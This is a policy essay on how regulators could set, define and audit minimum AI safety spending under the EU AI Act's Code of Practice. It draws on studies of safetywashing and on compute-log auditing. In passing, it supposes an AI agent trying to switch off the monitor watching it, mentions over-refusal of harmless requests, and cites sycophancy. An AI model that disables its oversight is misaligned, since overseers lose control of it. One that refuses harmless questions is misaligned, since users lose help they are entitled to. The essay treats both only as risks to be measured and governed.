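The rules on training compute show that the EU is willing to demand detailed figures. The AI Act requires developers to document the compute used to train a general-purpose model, and the code includes a standard form for this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form covers compute and energy use for both training and inference. The AI Office can request this information but must keep it confidential. Companies can therefore measure compute and report it to a regulator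 without revealing it to competitors.

An earlier draft of the code would have had developers estimate the compute for a training run before starting it, and some objected that this would be an extra burden. The drafters answered that training runs cost so much that no company would start one without an estimate. The same reasoning applies in part to safety, because a company short of chips has to decide how many each team may use.

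The comparison is limited, though, because a training run is a single large job with a clear purpose, whereas safety compute is spread over many smaller jobs that someone has to classify. Training-run compute would also be a poor denominator for calculating the share of compute devoted to safety, since final runs use only a small part of R&D compute.

### The percentages that drafters removed

The final code has no numerical targets for safety work, but an earlier draft suggested some. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published on 19 December 2024, listed "potential key performance indicators" for many of its measures. One was the share of research staff hours that a company spent on exploratory safety research. The suggested target was 10 percent for all companies except small and medium-sized ones and those that released only open-source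 models.

For a hypothetical developer with 1,000 researchers, the target would have been the equivalent of 100 of them working full-time on exploratory safety research. The drafters meant work such as open-ended searches for dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Routine evaluations, filters and security might not have counted, so a company could have reached 10 percent and still had to pay for much other safety work. The target measured only hours, so a company could also have met it while giving those researchers almost no chips.

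Two other targets concerned elicitation, the technical work of getting a model to show everything it can do. For the most serious risks, the target for engineering hours spent on elicitation was 75 percent of the hours spent on the company's largest project outside safety. For lesser risks, it was 33 percent.

These targets would have been hard to apply. The draft didn't define a project, so a company could have halved its target by splitting its largest project into two equal ones. The draft was also unclear about whether the target applied to each evaluation or to all of them together. A company with ten evaluations of serious risks would have had a target of 300,000 hours under the first reading and 30,000 under the second.

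The drafters called the indicators preliminary and asked for comments. It isn't clear that missing a target would have violated the code. Still, an official 10 percent target would have given regulators, employees and journalists a number to compare each company with.

In March 2025 the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* removed all the indicators, told readers not to expect any in the final version, and strengthened the commitments on reporting instead. Both drafts said that measures should be hard to circumvent and should avoid unnecessary proxies, which are easy to measure but only loosely related to the real goal. This principle may help explain the change, since staff hours are a proxy for safety and companies can reclassify them.

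The final code dropped the second draft's numerical target for research, but some of its other changes strengthened the wording on resources. Both versions call for "appropriate" resources, but only the final code lists the four types and requires the management body to oversee how the company allocates them. The second draft promised evaluators enough time, and the final code suggests how much. The final code also requires companies to include the resources given to evaluators in the model report.

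Other changes weakened it. The second draft would have required companies to check every six months whether the resources in their framework were still proportional to the risks, and to send the result to the AI Office. In the final code, the regular check is annual and covers whether the company's "processes and measures" are appropriate, without mentioning resources, and companies don't automatically have to send the result to the AI Office. Under the second draft, companies were also expected to publish their frameworks and model reports, with some redactions. The final code requires only summaries, and only where publication would help with systemic risk.

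### How the AI Office could ask for figures

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

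Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose. The AI Office could, for instance, ask a signatory how many full-time staff and chip-hours it used in the past year to evaluate, monitor and secure its models. It could also ask for the papers in which the board reviewed these amounts. The signatory would struggle to call these questions irrelevant, because it promised that the resources would be appropriate and that its management body would oversee them.

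The AI Office would find it harder to justify asking how much the company spends on R&D in total. Article 55 concerns whether a developer controls the risks from its models, and an official can judge whether a monitoring team is large enough without knowing what the company spends on research into new products. The Office might therefore learn that the hypothetical developer spent $300 million on safety without learning that this was 10 percent of its R&D budget. It could argue that the R&D total shows how much the company could have afforded to spend on safety, but that amount may be more than was necessary.

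Under the AI Act, a developer that ignored such a request or gave a misleading answer could be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaches of Article 55. For the hypothetical developer, with revenue of $12 billion, the maximum would be $360 million, which is more than its entire safety budget and far above the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

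The public might never see the figures. The act's confidentiality rules protect what companies send to the AI Office, and the act doesn't require the office to publish its requests. Disclosure would then put no public pressure on a company to spend more on safety.

The AI Office also needs people who can interpret the answers. When the code came out, the experts responsible for its safety chapter called for a large increase in the AI Office's staff, including 100 people in its AI safety unit. They praised the existing staff but warned that it was small and constantly faced urgent deadlines. They also asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel. A developer's employee who reported that a safety team had lost half its chips could save officials months of requests.

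### Companies that haven't signed

A developer that hasn't signed the code must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 8.2.

A company that hasn't signed the code hasn't promised to provide the four types of resources or to describe what its evaluators receive. If the AI Office thought the company's safety team was too small, it would have to argue from Article 55 alone that the company couldn't assess and reduce its risks with so few people. The AI Office could still cite the code as evidence of what other developers consider reasonable, but the company could reply that it had chosen a different method.

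The Commission can request information from every developer with duties under the act, including those that haven't signed the code. The AI Office has more reason to use this power with non-signatories, because it receives no regular model reports from them unless they choose to send something similar. A non-signatory could therefore end up giving the AI Office more figures about its safety resources than a signatory whose reports were thorough.

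### How an official could challenge an allocation

With no percentage to refer to, an official would have to show that a particular team couldn't do its job. Suppose the hypothetical developer uses AI agents to write much of its software. In its framework, it promises that an automated monitor will check the agents' actions and that staff will review everything the monitor flags within a week. The monitor flags 600 transcripts a week, and each takes half an hour to review, for a total of 300 hours. The company's four reviewers each work 35 hours a week, or 140 hours together, so more than half of the flagged transcripts go unread.

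The official could argue that this allocation is too small to be "suitable" for its purpose. Every signatory must address the risk of loss of control. The company chose human review as a safeguard, but its reviewers can't keep up, and it would need at least nine to read everything on time. The argument would be stronger if the team had asked for more staff and been refused, or if an unread transcript showed an agent trying to switch off its monitor.

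The official could also compare the company with its rivals. The glossary defines best practice as the methods that developers of such models accept as best, and the AI Office receives model reports from all the signatories. If most of them gave evaluators five weeks and one company gave them five days, the official could ask that company to explain the difference. But the comparison works better for testing than for other safety work, because the reports only have to describe the resources used for testing. Confidentiality could also make it hard for the AI Office to use one company's figures openly against another.

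The company might reply that it doesn't need nine reviewers because a second AI system dismisses 60 percent of the flags as false alarms. That leaves 240 transcripts and 120 hours of work, which four people can manage. The introduction to the code's safety chapter supports this kind of defence, since it recognises more efficient methods that achieve equal or better safety. The dispute would then shift from staff numbers to whether the second system was dismissing real dangers, which the official would have to find out.

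A failure of oversight would be easier to prove. If board papers and executives' records showed that the management body had never looked at the safety teams' budget or compute, the company would have broken its promise in Measure 8.2, whatever the amounts were. The Commission would still have to show a breach of Article 55 to impose a fine for poor risk management, because the code is voluntary. But a company that had ignored Measure 8.2 could no longer rely on that part of the code in its defence.

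Officials would find it hardest to show that a company spends too little on long-term research. Unread transcripts can show that a monitoring team is too small, and unfinished tests can show the same for an evaluation team, but no similar backlog shows how many interpretability researchers a company needs. An official who thought 3 percent of R&D was too little for such research could not cite a number in the code, now that the 10 percent target is gone. The company could say that its current safeguards worked, and the official would have to prove that more research was necessary to control risks from its existing models.

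## What would count as safety spending?

A fixed percentage would spare officials the argument over how much safety research is enough, but they would still have to decide which work counts as safety. A developer can pass or fail a one-third rule with the same staff, chips and projects, depending on how officials define safety.

### One budget under five definitions

Suppose a large developer has an R&D budget of $6 billion. It spends $0.24 billion on alignment and interpretability research, $0.12 billion on tests for dangerous capabilities, $0.48 billion on monitoring and safeguards, and $0.36 billion on security. It also spends $0.84 billion on training its models to give answers that people prefer and to refuse harmful requests. Each row of the table adds one kind of work to the row above.

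| Work counted as safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and interpretability | $0.24 billion | 4% |
| Plus dangerous-capability tests | $0.36 billion | 6% |
| Plus monitoring and safeguards | $0.84 billion | 14% |
| Plus security | $1.20 billion | 20% |
| Plus preference and refusal training | $2.04 billion | 34% |

A one-third minimum would require $2 billion. The developer would fall $1.76 billion short if the law counted only alignment and interpretability, but would exceed the minimum by $40 million if it counted everything in the table.

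The cheapest way to comply would therefore be to raise the reported safety share by reclassifying existing work. Counting preference and refusal training as safety spending adds 14 percentage points to that share without making any model safer. But the developer would fail again if an auditor decided that just 5 percent of that training was ordinary product development.

Even the 34 percent could be a bookkeeping error. Suppose $0.40 billion of the monitoring bill is the cost of running filters on customers' requests. Ordinary accounts would treat this as a cost of serving customers, so it wouldn't be part of the $6 billion R&D budget. A company that counted it as safety spending but left it out of the base would be comparing two different things. There are two consistent ways to calculate the share:

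without the filters: $1.64 billion / $6 billion ≈ 27%

with the filters in both: $2.04 billion / $6.4 billion ≈ 32%

The developer fails either way. The error would also grow with sales. If customers used the models three times as much, the filters might cost $1.2 billion, and the mismatched share would rise to 47 percent without any additional research. Using total spending as the base would avoid this problem, because total spending includes the cost of serving customers.

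### The safetywashing study

This developer passes only if preference and refusal training counts as safety spending, so it matters whether such training makes models safer or just more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated the related question of whether models score higher on safety tests simply because they are more capable. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as progress on safety.

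The researchers first gave each model a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score is a weighted sum of the model's standardised results, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. For the 26 chat models in the main analysis, it captured about 71 percent of that variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is the same, −100 percent means it is reversed, and a figure near zero means there is little relationship.

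| Test | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
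| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench look much like additional capability tests. The comparison slightly exaggerates the resemblance, because a combined score is less noisy than a single test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests closely tracked capability.

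The negative figures matter just as much for a spending rule. More capable models were more likely to give users the answers they wanted to hear, and they contained more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Developers can't expect these problems to disappear as models improve, so there is a strong case for counting work on them as safety spending.

Later research partly confirms these findings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other tests of the same property. This pattern held for models released both before and after October 2024.

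The two studies partly disagree about bias. Ren and colleagues found that bias tests generally didn't track capability, although they warned that some did. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result companies report for new models, was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model might miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

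Desai and colleagues also found that the scoring method could affect the rankings more than the property a test was meant to measure. Jailbreak tests usually need a judge to read the model's answers, whereas most capability tests have a single correct answer. Some of the difference that Ren and colleagues found between the two kinds of test may therefore come from the scoring. Scoring can't explain all of it, because MT-Bench also uses a judge and its scores still tracked capability closely.

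*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that metrics from the same safety test can differ in how closely they track general capability. R-Judge asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The test's main score had a correlation of 0.76 with a general knowledge exam, but the share of harmless records that models correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. A model that called every record unsafe would have outscored five of the 21 real models on the main score.

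Small samples add to the uncertainty. The 0.16 figure came from 20 models, and it was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine. The 2024 study has a better sample, with 26 chat models, but the study's percentages could still change considerably with a different selection.

These studies compared finished models and didn't examine spending or individual research projects, so they can give a misleading picture of the work behind a score. The Brier score, for example, rewards both accuracy and stated confidence that matches it. It can fairly compare two methods of improving confidence estimates on the same model, but across different chat models it had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy. A regulator could reasonably refuse to count a rising TruthfulQA score as evidence of safety work, but couldn't conclude from it that the team was doing capability research.

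### Preference and refusal training

In preference training, people or another model compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts its model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. The argument for counting this as safety spending is that it teaches models what people actually want, which matters because a system can follow an instruction literally and still cause harm.

One argument against counting training on human preferences as safety spending is that it also rewards competence, because people prefer competent answers. Much of this training concerns commercial tasks such as writing code and summarising documents. Ren and colleagues found that some of the best models without chat training outperformed many chat models on MT-Bench, which suggests that raw capability mattered a great deal. Developers would also pay for most of this training without a law requiring it.

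Refusal training has a better claim to count as safety spending, because it teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, such as one for instructions on making a nerve agent, without making the model more capable. But Desai and colleagues found that models with better scores on refusal tests tended to do worse on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model also rejects harmless requests. A company's spending on refusals could therefore count even if its main effect was to annoy customers by making the model reject harmless questions, such as those about household bleach.

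Developers often do both kinds of training in the same run, so they would need a rule for splitting the cost. They could split it in proportion to the number of training examples of each kind, or count only the extra cost of adding refusals. If refusals accounted for $0.12 billion of the invented developer's $0.84 billion, counting them would raise its safety share from 20 to 22 percent. It would have to count nearly all of the $0.84 billion to reach a third.

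### Interpretability and robustness

Almost everyone would count interpretability research as safety spending. Customers rarely pay for it directly, and it could reveal a dangerous goal that a model's behaviour doesn't show. But a team that finds out why a model fails at arithmetic could use the same methods to fix the fault, which would make the company's product more capable. The 2024 study left out interpretability for lack of established tests, so it can't show how common this is.

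Robustness, or reliable behaviour under unusual or hostile conditions, is harder to classify as a whole. Those who count it as safety work argue that preventing rare failures is different from improving average performance, just as getting better at surviving poison doesn't make a person more intelligent. Critics reply that self-driving cars aren't widely used because they aren't robust enough, so making them more robust would also make them more capable.

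Each argument holds for some kinds of robustness. More capable models mostly did better on older tests that alter the wording of questions or add typing errors, with correlations of 46 to 82 percent between capability and results. On three jailbreak tests, more capable models tended to do worse, with correlations of −28 to −43 percent. A rule could therefore count work on jailbreak defences as safety spending but exclude work on handling misspelled questions.

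### Monitoring, content moderation and security

Monitoring deployed models can prevent harm directly. A filter that stops someone from getting help with a biological weapon may do more good that day than a year of interpretability research. The main objection to counting monitoring as safety spending is that its cost rises with sales, so a company could increase its safety spending just by winning more customers. A compute log like Dean and Larsen's, with monitoring as its own category, would let readers include or exclude it.

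Monitoring a company's own AI agents is different, because no customer is involved. It can catch an agent trying to disable its controls, but also one wasting chips or writing faulty code. A company might have bought the same system just to reduce errors.

Content moderation covers a wider range of harms, including spam, harassment, fraud and sexual images. Bengio and colleagues call for spending on "safety and ethical use", which would probably include much of this work. A rule limited to catastrophic risks would exclude most of it, even though the same filter might block both spam and weapons instructions. Companies also moderate content to protect their reputation and obey other laws, so much of this spending would continue without a required minimum.

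Security spending also serves both safety and commercial purposes. A thief who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so protecting the weights reduces the risk of misuse. But the weights are also among the company's most valuable secrets, so any sensible owner would guard them anyway. A law could count only protection beyond what an ordinary software company would buy, such as isolated computers that can withstand attacks by foreign intelligence services. Somebody would have to decide what counts as ordinary, and the answer would change as attacks improved.

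### Safety research by AI agents

AI agents now do some safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment published in April 2026 in which nine agents worked in parallel on a safety problem. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap on the task in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week.

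A rule that excluded such work would penalise a company for using a cheaper and possibly better method. But if the rule counted it, a company could inflate its reported safety spending by charging its safety team the price that customers pay. A company with Anthropic's ratio of revenue to serving costs, nearly seven to one, could in this way record $18,000 of compute as more than $120,000 of safety spending.

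The company might also want to count part of the cost of building the agents. If safety researchers accounted for a tenth of a model's internal use, the company could claim a tenth of the cost of training it. For a model that cost $2 billion to train, that would add $200 million, or more than 3 percentage points in the $6 billion example. The claim would be weak if the company had trained the model to sell it.

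Agents also make it easy to spend money on research that nobody needs. A company that hadn't met its minimum spending by December could set thousands of agents to work on safety questions and never read the results. Human researchers are harder to hire for a single month and would probably notice that their work was pointless.

### Ways to draw the line

The simplest test is the purpose the company states for the work. This test takes little effort to apply, and researchers often know best why they started a project. However, it makes it easy for companies to relabel other work as safety research. Ren and colleagues describe "safety by association", in which people treat work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. A company could exploit this by moving capability researchers into its safety department.

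A company can also change what it says the money is for, as OpenAI did when it restated its 20 percent pledge. In the $6 billion example, at most 4 percent of the budget would go to aligning superintelligent AI, while 20 or even 34 percent could count as company-wide "safety efforts."

A legislature could instead write a fixed list of activities. It could start from the nine research areas in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues, which include oversight, robustness, interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities and resilience to misuse. The hypothetical developer could clearly count its alignment, interpretability and testing work, which would give it a share of 6 percent. Protecting weights and running filters aren't on the list, so to count them the developer would have to argue that they fall under the paper's general phrase about safety and ethical use.

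A list of qualifying work is predictable, but companies would describe their projects to fit it. A team making a coding product more reliable could call its work robustness research. The list would also go out of date, since one written in 2020 might well have left out monitoring AI agents that write a company's own software.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest settling doubtful cases against the company. They want to limit capability research, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than leave real capability research uncounted. They exempt "narrow safety activities" but would consider dropping the exemption if it proved too hard to apply. A safety spending minimum can't drop its safety category, though it could also settle doubtful cases against the company by giving no credit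 for mixed research, as Anthropic did for research that served safety and capability equally. But a company might then abandon a valuable mixed project for a less useful one that counted in full.

In principle, the best test is the work's expected effect on risk. Assessors could give partial credit for mixed research and subtract credit if it sped up the arrival of dangerous capabilities. If they gave the hypothetical developer half credit for its preference and refusal training and full credit for its other safety work, its share would be 27 percent. To reach a third, it would need credit for more than 95 percent of that training.

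But nobody can measure these effects reliably. Besides estimating capability gains, as the AI Futures Project suggests, auditors would need to know how much the research reduced the risk of disaster, often years before anyone used it. The capability gains matter a lot in Gan's model, where a regulator loses little by fixing a constant safety share before knowing how well safety research works, unless that research also advances capability.

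Assessors would also have to agree on what makes a model safer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may be judged less safe than the much older GPT-2, because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. Making GPT-5 more truthful might improve its answers to patients, but also to people who want to poison someone.

The remaining test counts only work that the company would not have done anyway for commercial reasons. It comes closest to the purpose of a minimum, which is to produce additional safety work. It would exclude nearly all preference training, much of the content moderation and most ordinary security. If it also excluded work that other laws already require, many dangerous-capability tests would no longer count, and the invented developer would be left with about 4 percent.

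This test depends on knowing what a company would have done without the rule, and its managers have an incentive to say they would have done nothing. If a regulator used the company's spending before the law as a baseline, a company that had voluntarily spent a lot would get less credit than one that had spent nothing. Safeguards adopted for commercial reasons can also be useful. A filter that blocks a bioweapon recipe works just as well if the company installed it to avoid bad publicity.

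Of these tests, a fixed list that gave no credit for mixed research would probably be the easiest to apply, as long as someone updated it regularly. The required minimum would have to be much lower than a third, though. If the law counted only alignment, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, a 10 percent minimum would make the invented developer spend another $240 million on them, while a one-third minimum that counted everything in the table would require no additional spending.

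## How could a regulator check that a minimum was met?

Once a law defines which work counts as safety, a regulator must still check whether a company did as much of it as it reported. An auditor could compare the company's records with its suppliers' bills, then examine a random sample of the work. The difficulty would depend on whether the minimum applies to money, compute or staff time.

### Choosing what to count

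*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI systems have taken over AI research. None of them measures the share of resources devoted to safety, but several rely on records that an auditor of safety spending would need.

Companies keep good records of money. They already track R&D spending for budgets and taxes, and Chan and colleagues suggest that standard tax definitions of R&D could make companies easier to compare. One of their metrics is the capital share:

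capital share = R&D compute costs / total R&D spending

The hypothetical developer spends $2.5 billion of its $3 billion R&D budget on compute, so its capital share is 83 percent. If k is the capital share, c is safety's share of R&D compute, and l is safety's share of all other R&D spending, then

safety share of R&D budget = kc + (1 − k)l

For example, a developer that spends about 83 percent of its R&D budget on compute and the rest on staff might give safety 6 percent of the compute and 30 percent of the staff budget, which is 10 percent overall. If compute grew to 95 percent of R&D spending, the same 6 and 30 percent would come to only 7.2 percent overall.

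An auditor could also use the formula to catch impossible claims. Suppose a company with a capital share of 90 percent reports that a quarter of its R&D budget went to safety. For that to be true, at least 16.7 percent of its R&D compute must have gone to safety, even if all its researchers worked only on safety. If its compute records show 8 percent, the report is wrong.

Compute measures the work more directly than spending does. Chan and colleagues expect developers to track compute carefully, because they must control costs and reserve chips months ahead for large training runs. Sorting that compute by purpose seems harder, since Anthropic's labels for the week in July were best-effort.

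Chips also differ in how much work they do per hour. Suppose a developer's new chips do four times as much work per hour as its old ones. If it uses the old chips for 2.5 million hours of safety work and the new ones for 7.5 million hours of everything else, safety work accounts for 25 percent of the hours but less than 8 percent of the computing power. Dean and Larsen would therefore convert all hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, and have companies publish the conversion rates.

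Staff time is the weakest of the three units. Payroll records show how many people belong to each team, but a company can rename a team or move people into it without changing what they do. Chan and colleagues propose software that would use AI to categorise what researchers have on their screens. This would reveal more than a headcount, but it would miss thinking done away from the computer, and employees might object to the surveillance. The proposed categories, such as debugging code and reviewing AI output, also don't separate safety research from capability research.

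Headcounts will become less meaningful as AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni. If 100 of a company's 400 researchers worked on safety, but only 1,500 of its 30,000 agents did, safety would have 25 percent of the people but 5 percent of the agents. Headcounts can also mislead about the trend, because a company may hire more researchers for tasks that AI can't yet do, even as AI takes over most of the others.

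A regulator could probably verify a minimum most easily if it were measured in converted chip-hours and cross-checked against spending records. The regulator could still use staff figures to identify a safety team with plenty of chips but too few people to plan experiments or read the results.

The breakdown of compute is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect it confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. The regulator would still need each company's figures, because in an industry-wide total one company's large safety effort could hide another's shortfall.

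### Complete records

The reporting rule would have to settle details that companies could otherwise choose in their own favour, such as whether total compute includes idle chips. These chips, such as spares and new machines that haven't started work, account for 7 percent of compute in Dean and Larsen's example company. Suppose a developer has 10 million chip-hours, of which 700,000 are idle and 2.33 million go to safety. Its safety share is 23.3 percent if the total includes idle hours and 25 percent if it doesn't, so it would meet a 25 percent minimum only if the rule excluded them.

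The developer would then need a log of every job. For R&D, Dean and Larsen propose recording each job's owner, its code and datasets, and the chips and hours it used. The log would also link each job to any agents or further jobs it started. Without those links, a small job with a safety label could launch an agent that starts a large training run.

Someone has to label each computing job as safety work or other work. Chan and colleagues suggest using one AI classifier for the jobs that researchers submit to the company's chips and another for the transcripts of its internal AI agents. A rule could require companies to label each job when it starts and to keep a record of later changes. A company that relabeled jobs as safety work late in the year to meet the minimum would then have to explain why.

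Next, the auditor would check that the log was complete. Ten million chip-hours is roughly what 30,000 chips provide running continuously for two weeks, so the company should have owned or rented about that many. If the chip-hours billed by its suppliers and those provided by its own data centres add up to 11 million, the company would have to account for the million missing from the log.

A regulator could also check a developer's figures against outside estimates. The estimates described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) include computing capacity that developers rent from others, so they could reveal a data centre left out of those figures, but they are too rough to settle a difference of a few percent.

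### Checking a sample of the claimed work

Suppose the totals match, and the developer claims 2.5 million of its 10 million chip-hours as safety work. That is exactly 25 percent, the legal minimum. The auditor picks 400 of the claimed hours at random, looks up the job that each belonged to, and rejects 48 of them, or 12 percent, because the jobs aren't on the law's list. The 95 percent interval, which allows for the luck of the draw, is

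12% ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 12% ± 3%

The true rejection rate is therefore probably between 9 and 15 percent. The corrected safety share is

25% × (1 − 0.12) = 22%

with a range of about 21 to 23 percent. Even the top of the range is below the minimum, and the best estimate of the shortfall is 300,000 chip-hours.

A company that claimed more than the 25 percent minimum would be harder to judge. If it claimed 28 percent and the auditor again rejected 12 percent of that, the corrected share would be 24.6 percent, with a range of about 23.7 to 25.5 percent, which includes the minimum. The auditor would need to sample roughly 2,500 hours to show that the company had fallen short. The law would have to specify whether the company or the regulator gets the benefit of the doubt, because a company that gets it can safely fall a little below the minimum, while one that doesn't has to aim somewhat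 above it.

Sampling hours is better than sampling jobs, because a job that used 100,000 hours is then 100 times as likely to be picked as one that used 1,000. A company therefore can't hide one mislabelled training run among thousands of small, genuine experiments. But if one job used a tenth of the claimed hours, about 40 of the 400 sampled hours would come from it. Misclassifying that job would change the estimated safety share by 2.5 percentage points, and the interval doesn't account for such mistakes.

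Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. Readers might spot a suspicious project, but 30 is too few to estimate the rejection rate precisely. If an auditor rejected four of them, the true rate could be from about 5 to 30 percent.

Larger samples take a lot of work. If every sampled hour comes from a different job and each review takes three hours, a sample of 400 hours needs 400 reviews and 1,200 hours of staff time, about two weeks' work for 17 people. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish their figures every two weeks, but a regulator might check a sample of this size only once or twice a year.

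Sampling also can't correct a false total. If the auditor had found another million chip-hours that the developer left out of its log, the safety share would have fallen further.

| | Safety chip-hours | Total chip-hours | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's claim | 2.5 million | 10 million | 25% |
| After rejecting 12% of the claimed hours | 2.2 million | 10 million | 22% |
| After also adding the missing hours | 2.2 million | 11 million | 20% |

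### Interviews, whistleblowers and penalties

Auditors could interview staff to learn what logs don't show. They could ask the owner of a doubtful compute job what the experiment was for and who used the result, and ask safety researchers whether they got the chips the company reported. An interview with Leike's team at OpenAI in early 2024 would probably have revealed its trouble getting compute.

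The AI Futures Project thinks whistleblower interviews and protections could be enough to verify its minimum for external inference if the government imposed harsh penalties. It would still prefer auditors with the same access as a privileged employee. For a safety minimum, the protections should cover the engineers who schedule jobs and the accountants who add up the costs, since they may learn of a false total before safety researchers do.

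The penalty has to be larger than what the company gains by cheating, after allowing for the chance that nobody finds out. If G is the gain, p the probability of detection and F the fine, then cheating doesn't pay when

p × F > G

If the developer falls short by 300,000 chip-hours every two weeks, and each hour is worth $3 in another use, it gains about $23 million a year. If the regulator has a one-in-four chance of catching it, the fine has to be more than $94 million to deter this. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too low unless a court found many violations. The regulator could also order the company to make up the missing hours, although a rushed catch-up might produce poor research.

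Dean and Larsen expect that legal liability for false figures would make chief executives and boards check the numbers themselves. But they warn that liability wouldn't prevent deliberate deception by executives, or a conspiracy among employees that the executives didn't know about.

Auditors may also have reasons to be lenient. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares auditors that AI companies choose and pay with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans and could switch agencies if one refused to give the top rating. Any penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl also notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000.

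*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends several safeguards to keep auditors independent of the companies they audit. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable result, and wait before taking a job in the industry. A separate body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The regulator could go further by choosing the auditors and paying them from a fee on all developers.

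### Cheating that a sample would miss

A company could fill its quota with low-value work, such as running the same test for jailbreaks thousands of times. Every hour the auditor sampled might be on the law's list, so the auditor would reject none. To prevent this, the law could require the company to write down a research question before each large job and later report what it learned and who used the result. Auditors could refuse to count the hours if they found no sign that anyone had read the results. But officials would then have to judge the quality of research. Good experiments often fail, and researchers who feared that failures wouldn't count might choose unambitious projects.

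If the minimum were measured in money, a company could also inflate its reported spending by overcharging its safety team for chips. The regulator could check a sample of computing jobs and confirm that they were genuine without detecting the markup. It could require companies to report actual costs, but it would then need rules for dividing the costs of electricity, buildings and chip depreciation between safety and other work.

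A minimum set in chip-hours avoids the pricing problem, but a safety team could still reserve 1,000 chips and use only 300. Auditors would need records of how heavily the chips were used, and would have to allow for the idle time that experiments normally involve.

A developer could also raise its safety share by moving capability research to an affiliate. Suppose it uses 2 million of its 10 million chip-hours for safety, a share of 20 percent. If an affiliate takes over 2 million hours of capability research, the developer's own total falls to 8 million and its safety share rises to 25 percent without any more safety work. The two forms of evasion that most worry Dean and Larsen are external compute and misclassified capability research.

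The rule could count the whole corporate group as one developer and include compute that outside firms use on its behalf. Dean and Larsen would also have companies state that they aren't evading the rules in this way, which would make it harder to call a violation an accounting mistake. But auditors would need access to more companies, some of them abroad, and a contractor that prepares training data for five developers would have to divide its chip-hours among them.

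If a report covers only part of the year, a developer can bunch its safety work into that period. For example, it could use 10 percent of its compute for safety for 11 months and 40 percent in the month it reported. If its total compute was the same each month, its average for the year would be 12.5 percent. Continuous logs and an annual average would reveal this, but they would require storing and protecting a detailed record of everything the company runs.

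An annual average still lets a company postpone safety work. A developer that gave safety 20 percent of its computing power for 11 months could reach an average of 25 percent by giving it 80 percent in December, when its researchers might have no good use for so many chips. A lower minimum for each quarter, say 15 percent, would limit this, but it would also leave the company less freedom to run a very large training job for several months.

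### What auditors and cloud providers can see

Most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When a developer gives outsiders private information, it usually does so under a special contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence that an audit could provide. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. The top two levels aren't yet feasible. Only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, so a current audit of a safety share could miss a well-organised fraud.

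Some companies are giving outside evaluators more access. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has had employee-level access to Anthropic's systems, according to the AI Futures Project. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The White House accord calls for outside auditors but does not name them or set detailed standards for what they must test, according to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

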